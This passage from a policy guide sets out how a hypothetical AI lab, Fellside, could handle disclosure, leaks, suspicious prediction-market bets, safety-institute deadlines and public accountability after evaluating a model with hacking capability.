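The transcript also shows how capable the model is. Fellside therefore publishes the judgement, as it would after a leaked headline, and withholds the exploit. In its public statement, it doesn't link to the transcript or say whether the exploit works, because attackers could use that to decide whether to look for the file. It shares the link and whether the exploit works privately with the maker and the cyber-defence agency.

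There is less reason for secrecy once an exploit has spread widely. Project Zero may publish details that others have already made public, according to Silvanovich, and Anthropic may shorten its wait after a patch if that would help defenders stop attacks. Fellside could then publish the signs of an attack so that hospitals could look for them, but still withhold the working code. If the leak contained instructions for making a biological weapon, Fellside should not publish them even if they had spread widely, because no software update would make them harmless.

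The investigation should be easier than one into a leaked headline because only four testers and the CAISI officials who visited Fellside's offices had permission to open the transcript. Investigators also need to check any other account that could have opened the file.

### Suspicious bets or trades

On 1 June, a new account on a prediction market bets $8,000 that Fellside will launch a model by the end of the month. Small bets can be worth investigating too. KGTV's *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026) reports that the prediction market Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets on a White House appointment.

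The general counsel asks the records officer to preserve the logs without alerting the people on the access list. The officer then checks who opened the result in the two hours before the bet. If each of the 40 people has a 5% chance of opening it in any two-hour period, an average of two will have done so by coincidence, so finding two names would not be evidence that either person leaked the result.

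If the same account made three well-timed bets on different days, the evidence would be much stronger. The chance that a particular innocent person opened the file before all three is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. The chance that at least one of 40 innocent people did so is about 0.5%. Both figures are correct only if everyone opens the file equally often and at random times. A tester who uses it all day would match almost any bet, so the officer should compare each person's access before the bets with their usual pattern.

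The check has to include the outside evaluators. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a case at an accounting firm, whose staff see clients' private information much as evaluators do.

Fellside normally publishes nothing at this stage, because a statement would help confirm the launch date. It reports the bets to the platform and the regulator, which can find out who owns the account. The platform has its own reasons to help. *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (Hong, 2026), for example, reports that Kalshi has been trying to prove that it polices insider trading. If the odds move so far that reporters start asking about the result, Fellside should treat the bet as a leaked headline.

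A suspect may also have influenced the result. If one of the testers placed the bet, someone who had no part in the original judgement should review the result before the freeze.

### Changes for a safety institute

A safety institute doesn't control Fellside's launch date, so its testing agreement should set a publication deadline, such as launch day or 26 July, whichever comes first. The institute should freeze and hash its findings by 7 June, before Fellside reads them, so that readers can later see what changed. Fellside would then have five working days to request cuts.

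The institute's head of testing is responsible for the findings. Ministers take part only in the briefing on 16 June, and only if they have action to take. If a minister or official asks for a delay, the institute logs the request with the person's name and reason.

If a headline about the institute's test leaks, the institute and Fellside should publish together within four hours. Their agreement should let the institute publish a minimum summary if Fellside refuses. The institute has to send any urgent warning to Fellside as well as to the software's maker, because Fellside's staff may already be using the model.

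### Changes for a small lab

A lab with 12 employees can't hide the judgement from most of its staff or put a different person in charge of each step. The founder could both notify the government and handle publication, while one employee leads the testing. An outside law firm could keep the access log so that neither of them could alter it. The lab should still require two people to approve the release.

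Notifying the US government may be harder for a lab that has never seen the framework. Axios reported that the framework covers "state-of-the-art" models without clearly defining the term. Fortune (2026) found that even some companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. A small lab should write to CAISI on the day of its first result and keep a copy. If it has no answer by day −20, it should ask an outside evaluator to repeat the tests, and say in its system card that it did so because CAISI hadn't replied.

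A lab that plans to release open weights has to finish more of the work before launch, because it can't recall the model or repair every copy. It should delay the release until makers have fixed any serious flaws the model found in their products. It should also be slower to publish the techniques that drew out the model's hacking ability, since anyone could use them on a downloaded copy.

### If the launch moves or never happens

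Suppose that on 4 June, Fellside postpones the launch to 16 September to strengthen the model's safeguards. The final briefing moves with the launch, but the publication deadline stays at 26 July, so the results freeze must happen by 16 July. On 26 July Fellside publishes the judgement, overall scores and general method, using the model's code number if it hasn't announced the model. The revised version gets a new test with its own log entry and deadline.

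Project Zero's experience supports setting a deadline that nobody can renegotiate. Silvanovich writes that the team often had to contact a maker several times to agree on whether a flaw was fixed, and that these negotiations were becoming unmanageable.

The trading ban should last until both the result and the new date are public. If Fellside cancels the launch, it still publishes by 26 July, and the review of withheld detail follows 90 days later, in October. If staff keep using the model internally, Fellside keeps the access list and the emergency contacts.

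### A checklist for outsiders

When an organisation publishes its deadlines, outsiders can see if it misses them. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck counted ten flaws that Anthropic had still not revealed after its 90-day limit. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave the software's maintainers 30 more days.

An outsider could check Fellside's conduct from public records in the same way:

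- The public log shows that Fellside registered the test before it began and set a latest publication date.
- Fellside published by that date, or gave written reasons for the delay, with an expiry date and the name of the person responsible.
- The published result file matches the hash from the freeze, any correction has an explanation, and the log has no overdue, unopened entries.
- The system card gives the dates of the first result, the government notice and the freeze.
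- Each outside evaluator posted its own report and stated what Fellside had the power to change.
- A public list gives the job title of every official who saw the result early, with the reason and the time.
- The system card became available to everyone at the announced time, and nobody found it online earlier.
- Fellside published a timeline for any leak or urgent warning, showing whether it met its own limits.
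- The notice from the September review says what Fellside still withholds, why, and when the reviewer will look again.
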